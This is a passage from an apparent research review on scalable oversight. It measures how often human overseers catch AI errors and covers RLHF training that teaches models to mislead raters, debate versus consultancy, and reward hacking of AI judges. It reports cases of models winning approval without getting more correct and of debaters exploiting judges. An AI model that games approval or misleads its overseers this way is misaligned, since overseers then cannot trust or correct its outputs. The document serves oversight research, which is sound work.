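| No AI agreed with it | 2.0% | 967 |
| **Over-reliance:** the team was first right and switched to a wrong answer | 1.7% | 666 |
| At least one AI agreed with the team's right answer | 0.5% | 604 |
| No AI agreed with it | 12.9% | 62 |

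The 666 cases seem to include every question the team first got right, even when both AIs agreed with the team and there was no wrong answer to follow. The paper's formula would leave those out. The 62 cases in the last row are the closest match to an experiment with a single AI that is wrong. Teams gave up a right answer in eight of them (95% interval about 7% to 23%). The two main denominators also add up to 1,664, more than the 1,440 decisions Gor and colleagues report, so the exact rates should be treated with some caution. Neither of the two main rates is a catch rate, because both leave out questions on which the team and both AIs were wrong.

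About half of the missed opportunities came from 31 cases in which one AI made the same mistake as the team and the other was right. Gor and colleagues call this confirmation bias. It could equally be a reasonable response to the evidence, since two of the three opinions favoured the wrong answer and the team could not have known that this agreement was a coincidence.

The competition gave overseers several advantages that Recchia and colleagues' experiments had removed. The organisers commissioned questions on which people and AI would have different strengths. Players also saw over several rounds which AIs did well, and when the two AIs disagreed, teams' success in choosing the right one rose from 27% to 75%. Above all, the players knew a lot about trivia. People often recognise a right answer that they could not recall, because it makes sense of the clues. In 307 cases where teams revised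 their answer without following an AI consensus, they mostly relied on their own knowledge, and 91% of those choices were right. They went by the AIs' stated confidence in just 11 cases, and were right only about half the time.

In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), reviewers of court documents also did well with an AI that was more accurate than unaided people on every legal requirement they checked. People who worked with the AI generally did better than either the AI alone or unaided people, and they caught most of its mistakes. A reviewer can compare the AI's claim with the document it refers to, but someone who knows no Lojban cannot easily do the same with a Lojban sentence. The overseer's ability to recognise the evidence against a particular answer may therefore matter more than how much more accurate the AI is overall.

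### How old the models are

None of these experiments used a model released in 2026. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used the most recent model, Claude Opus 4.5, in a study of 507 people. In the part where a single AI argued for an assigned answer, people's accuracy was 51% before the conversation and 49% after it.

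| Experiment | Overseers | AI | AI alone | Overseers with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowman and colleagues, exam questions | 4 | Anthropic model, 2022 | 57% (66% with the best prompting) | 75% |
| Recchia and colleagues, first experiment | 192 | GPT-3.5, March 2023 | 75% | 71% |
| Recchia and colleagues, second experiment | 106 | GPT-4, June 2023 | 75% | 73% to 74% |
| Gor and colleagues | 23, in nine teams | Mixed, mostly 2024 and 2025 | 59% | 82% |

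The two experiments that come closest to pure scalable oversight, with overseers who knew almost nothing about the subject, used models from 2023. A newer AI would answer many of the same questions correctly, so an experimenter would need harder ones to collect enough errors. Those errors might also be harder to catch. Many of the successful overseers in the first experiment relied on GPT-3.5 contradicting itself, and they would not have that clue with a model that gives the same wrong answer every time.

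## When the AI argues a side or is trained to win approval

Overseers lose a clue when an AI stops contradicting itself, so a catch rate depends on the particular AI as well as the people checking it. The rate can change when a developer retrains the AI or gives it new instructions.

After training, an AI may make different mistakes, or it may present the same mistakes more convincingly. Suppose an AI gets 100 of 1,000 questions wrong. Overseers catch 80% of the 60 obvious errors and 30% of the 40 subtle ones, or 60% overall. Training then removes 50 of the obvious errors and changes nothing else. Overseers now catch 20 of the remaining 50 errors, so the catch rate falls to 40%, even though no error has become more convincing and they miss 30 errors instead of 40.

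### Before and after training on approval

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate outputs, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the AI learns to produce outputs that score highly. If the raters miss some errors, training can reward outputs that only look right. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how such training affected overseers. The models were small and are now obsolete, but the study's design is still a good template.

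Thirty-five people judged answers to two-choice questions about long texts. They could consult the text and had three minutes per question. Ten programming students judged solutions to coding problems. They had ten minutes per problem and could run their own tests. The outputs came from a model before and after training, and overseers did not know which version they were judging. An output counted as approved if the overseer was more than 50% confident that it was correct.

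For the reading questions, Wen and colleagues trained the model with either a general reward, learned from users' preferences between chatbot answers, or a task-specific reward, learned from people's judgements of arguments about such texts. For programming, they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests of each program.

| | Reading, general reward | Reading, task-specific reward | Programming |
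|---|---|---|---|
| Change in correctness | −1.8 points | Little change | Little change |
| Change in approval | +9.4 points | +6.0 points | +14.3 points |
| Overseers' judgements that were mistaken | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs approved | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |
| Catch rate | 53.3% → 29.8% | 59.0% → 34.9% | 70.4% → 52.1% |

The last two rows cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the catch rate cannot fall just because the easy errors had gone, as it did in the invented example. A lower catch rate here means that the wrong outputs after training were harder to recognise. These rows leave out mistakes that only the trained model makes, so they do not give the catch rate overseers would have had when using the trained model.

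To get enough shared errors, the researchers sampled 100 questions that both versions got right and 100 that both got wrong. They added 50 on which the versions differed, then reweighted the results for correctness, approval and mistaken judgements to match the full set of questions.

More approval of wrong outputs could simply mean that overseers had become readier to accept everything. The first three rows allow a check, because

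share of all outputs that are right and approved = (correctness + approval − mistaken judgements) / 2

With the general reward, this share rose by only 0.1 points, or (−1.8 + 9.4 − 7.4) / 2. Nearly all of the 9.4-point rise in approval therefore came from wrong outputs, and overseers became worse at telling right outputs from wrong ones. If correctness did not change in the other two cases, the share was flat for programming and fell by about five points for reading with the task-specific reward.

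Overseers seemed to try just as hard when judging the trained model. Readers used their full three minutes with both versions, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's code (558 seconds versus 540). When Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for correctness instead, approval of wrong outputs rose much less.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the training was unrealistic. The software cut the texts so short that 86% to 88% of the reading examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question, and the reward models did not see the text at all. The AI could therefore learn to sound right but had little chance of learning to answer correctly. Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward, using full texts and a newer model, and accuracy rose from 49%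 to 72%.

In a reply included in the forum version of the critique, the original researchers say that such cuts are common in popular training software and that a reward model without the text represents people who lack the time to check it. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human trials, and they would be somewhat surprised if similar cuts explained most of the effect in programming. The measurements are still evidence that these overseers missed more of the trained models' errors. It is still unclear how often properly run training produces such a model.

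### Debate and consultancy

Irving and others proposed debate in 2018 as a method of scalable oversight. Two AIs argue for opposite answers, and the overseer picks one. Proponents hope that refuting a lie is easier than telling one convincingly. Experimenters usually compare debate with consultancy, in which they assign a single AI an answer to argue for.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) asked overseers questions about science-fiction stories that only the debaters could read. The debaters, most of them students who debated competitively, could show short verified quotations from the stories. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used similar questions with AI debaters. The table adds two newer experiments.

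| Experiment | Overseers | Who argues | Accuracy after debate | Accuracy after consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues (2023) | People | People | 84% | 74% |
| Michael and colleagues (2023) | People | GPT-4 | 78% | 80% |
| Khan and colleagues (2024) | People | GPT-4-Turbo | 88% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues (2024) | Language models | GPT-4-Turbo | 76% | 54% |
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) | People | GPT-4o | 70% | 60% |
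| Carro and colleagues (2026) | People | Claude Opus 4.5 | 58% | 49% |

Michael and colleagues found that the catch rate depended on who was arguing. Overseers caught human consultants arguing for a wrong answer 60% of the time, while overseers from the same pool caught GPT-4 doing so 87% of the time. They also rejected 26% of the right answers GPT-4 argued for, a higher share than for human consultants. Michael and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 was caught more often because it was bad at defending falsehoods, so a better arguer could lower the catch rate even if the overseers stayed the same.

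Khan and colleagues tested how an AI's persuasiveness affects overseers' accuracy, using language models as the overseers. They had each AI write as many as 16 versions of an argument and used the one that another model rated most persuasive. More persuasive debaters made the overseers more accurate, but more persuasive consultants made them less accurate. They did not run this comparison with people.

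Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) used only language models as overseers in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, which covered nine kinds of task. Debate beat consultancy on all of them. Debate was clearly better than letting the overseer answer without help only when the debaters had a text that the overseer could not see. On the other tasks, it had a small advantage or none.

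### A consultant that is usually right

In every experiment in the table, the consultant argued for the wrong answer about half the time, while an overseer in a debate always hears a case for the right answer. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that this difference probably makes consultancy easy to beat. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person questioning a chatbot about its answer is also in a kind of consultancy. In that case, though, the chatbot has chosen the answer itself and is often right.

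In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, overseers judged claims about COVID-19 with an AI consultant that was right in about half of the sessions. They sided with the consultant in 183 of 218 sessions when it was right (84%) and rejected its answer in 86 of 230 when it was wrong (37%). If they responded the same way to a consultant that was right 70% of the time, their accuracy would be about 70%, the same as with debate. With a consultant that was right 90% of the time, it would be 79%. Debate's advantage over a consultant that is wrong half the time therefore does not establish that debate leads to more accurate decisions than a usually reliable AI would.

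Accuracy is only part of the comparison, though, because in both cases the overseers would still catch only 37% of the consultant's errors. If debate were 70% accurate whether the AI's own answer was right or wrong, using it to check that answer would catch 70% of errors and reject 30% of right answers. The d′ would be about 1.05, compared with 0.67 for consultancy, so overseers would still tell right answers from wrong ones better with debate. This assumption may overstate how well debate works, since an AI that gets a question wrong may also argue badly for the right answer.

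The same calculation for Michael and colleagues' results gives a d′ of about 2.0 for debate between people and 1.4 for human consultants. When GPT-4 argues instead, d′ is higher for consultancy (1.8) than for debate (1.5).

Kenton and colleagues compared consultancy and debate more directly by letting the AI choose its answer. When the AI argued alone, a setup called open consultancy, the model overseers were equally convinced by its right and wrong answers. When a second AI argued against the choice, they accepted far fewer wrong answers and slightly fewer right ones. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* also avoids forcing the single AI to defend falsehoods, but its overseers are models too.

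None of the human experiments in the table makes this comparison. Recchia and colleagues came closest. They tested arguments for both answers using an AI that was usually correct, but found a gain on wrong answers only in an exploratory analysis.

### Measuring whether a method rewards the truth

An AI that usually chooses the right answer creates the opposite problem. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) describes a hypothetical method, OpenTrust, in which the AI picks an answer and the overseer always believes it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the right answer over 90% of the time on a sample of school mathematics problems, so OpenTrust would score better than most real methods even though it provides no oversight.

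They propose measuring how much better an AI does by arguing for the truth than by arguing for a falsehood:

agent score difference = ln(*p*₁) − ln(*p*₂)

Here *p*₁ is the probability that the overseer gives the AI's answer when the AI argues for the true one, and *p*₂ is the probability when it argues for the false one. If these are 0.8 and 0.6, the difference between their natural logarithms is 0.29. Under OpenTrust both are 1, so the difference is zero. The measure does not depend on how often the AI would choose to tell the truth, so it can be used to compare debate with either kind of consultancy.

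In practice, the researchers used a version based on squared errors, because the logarithm of zero is infinite. As printed, its formula simplifies to 2 × (*p*₁ − *p*₂). If overseers only accept or reject, this is twice the gap between the catch rate and the false-alarm rate, so it can change when only their threshold for rejecting moves. For the COVID-19 claims, its value is about 0.43 for consultancy and 0.80 for debate.

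Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried the measure on 100 school mathematics problems, with GPT-4o-mini as the overseer.

| Method | Score (maximum 2) |
|---|---|
| Debate | 1.37 to 1.42 |
| Overseer decides without hearing the AI | 1.24 |
| Overseer reads one argument | 1.23 |
| Consultancy | 0.28 to 0.37 |

Debate gave the AI a much stronger incentive to be truthful than consultancy did, but only a slightly stronger one than rewarding it for agreeing with the overseer's existing beliefs. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues say consultancy did poorly because talking with the AI made the overseer easier to manipulate. But the consultants also had different instructions, which told them that it did not matter whether their answer was correct, and this may explain part of the drop.

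The measure also requires an AI that will argue for falsehoods when told to. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues acknowledge that such an AI may be a poor imitation of one that misleads people without being asked.

### Where the newer human experiments leave debate

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* found that the advantage of debate over consultancy, which uses a single adviser, depended on what overseers already believed. Among the 34 overseers with mainstream views on COVID-19, accuracy was 71% after debate and 56% after consultancy. Among the 34 sceptics, it was 69% after debate and 64% after consultancy, a difference that could be chance (*p* = 0.2). Consultancy made the mainstream overseers less accurate than they had been beforehand (63%).

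Carro and colleagues used a much more capable AI and asked about scientific and technological developments that few people know about. About half the overseers in each group began with a false belief about the general subject. Accuracy rose from 41% to 58% after debate (*p* = 0.028) but did not improve after consultancy.

This is weaker evidence for debate than it looks. Overseers who ignored the debate and tossed a coin would also have raised their accuracy, from 41% to about 50%. The published percentages imply 92 people in the debate group, which gives a 95% interval of about 47% to 67% for their final accuracy. The nine-point advantage over consultancy has an interval of roughly −6 to +24 points. The result agrees with the earlier studies but does not show on its own that debate beats consultancy with a current AI.

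Overseers' confidence was more informative here than in the programming studies. Across the debate and group-discussion conditions, 61% of judgements made after a debate were right. Overseers made 28% of these judgements with at least 85% confidence, and 75% of those were right. Among language models judging the same debates, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though that fall could be due to chance.

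*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports persuasion experiments in which AI arguments for true and false claims were equally persuasive when people had little confidence in their own view. Arguments for false claims were relatively less persuasive only when people were already confident of the truth. In one experiment, true claims also had a smaller advantage over false ones when an AI was arguing than when a person was. An overseer who knows nothing about a subject may therefore learn very little from the AI's arguments alone.

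None of the human experiments in the table used an AI trained to win debates, although debate is meant mainly as a training method. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) tested such training with an AI judge. According to Carro and colleagues' summary, the trained model exploited flaws in its reward less than one trained on ordinary AI feedback. They also cite a study by Wells and others in which debaters became more accurate at mathematics but learned to exploit the judge. Human overseers' accuracy with untrained debaters may not carry over to trained ones.

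### When to measure again

An organisation should repeat the measurement whenever something changes the outputs that overseers see, such as a new model, more training, new instructions or a different way of presenting answers. A fixed schedule could miss an important change made the week after a test. Some AI systems also change without the user doing anything. Running a fixed set of questions through the AI every few weeks and scoring the answers automatically can reveal such changes. If the accuracy or style of the answers has shifted, the organisation should run a new trial with people.

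The trial should include the old version as well as the new one. Overseers may have improved with practice or become careless since the last test, and comparing the new catch rate with an old figure would confuse those changes with changes in the AI. Both versions answer the same questions, chance decides which version's answer each overseer sees, and nobody judges the same question twice. Three results are useful:

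- the catch rate for each version on questions that both got wrong
- the catch rate on all of each version's errors
- the number of errors that overseers accept per 1,000 outputs

In the invented example at the start of this section, the first would stay at 40%, the second would fall from 60% to 40%, and the third would improve from 40 to 30.

The programming result of Wen and colleagues gives an idea of the sample size needed. Detecting a fall in the catch rate from 70% to 52% with 80% power takes about 107 independent judgements of wrong outputs per version. If each overseer judges five wrong outputs and those five judgements are correlated at 0.2, it takes about 190 judgements per version. Detecting a fall from 70% to 60% would take about 350 independent judgements per version.

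If an AI is trained on overseers' approval, developers should test several times during training whether people can tell when it is wrong. They should use separate people and questions for these tests and keep the judgements out of the training data. Otherwise the AI could learn what convinces the testers. Approval that rises while correctness stays flat is a warning sign, but developers need an answer key to notice it.

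Developers could also include a group in which the AI is told to argue for wrong answers, to see how overseers would cope with deliberate persuasion. The result may not be a worst-case figure, because an AI may defend assigned falsehoods badly, as GPT-4 did.
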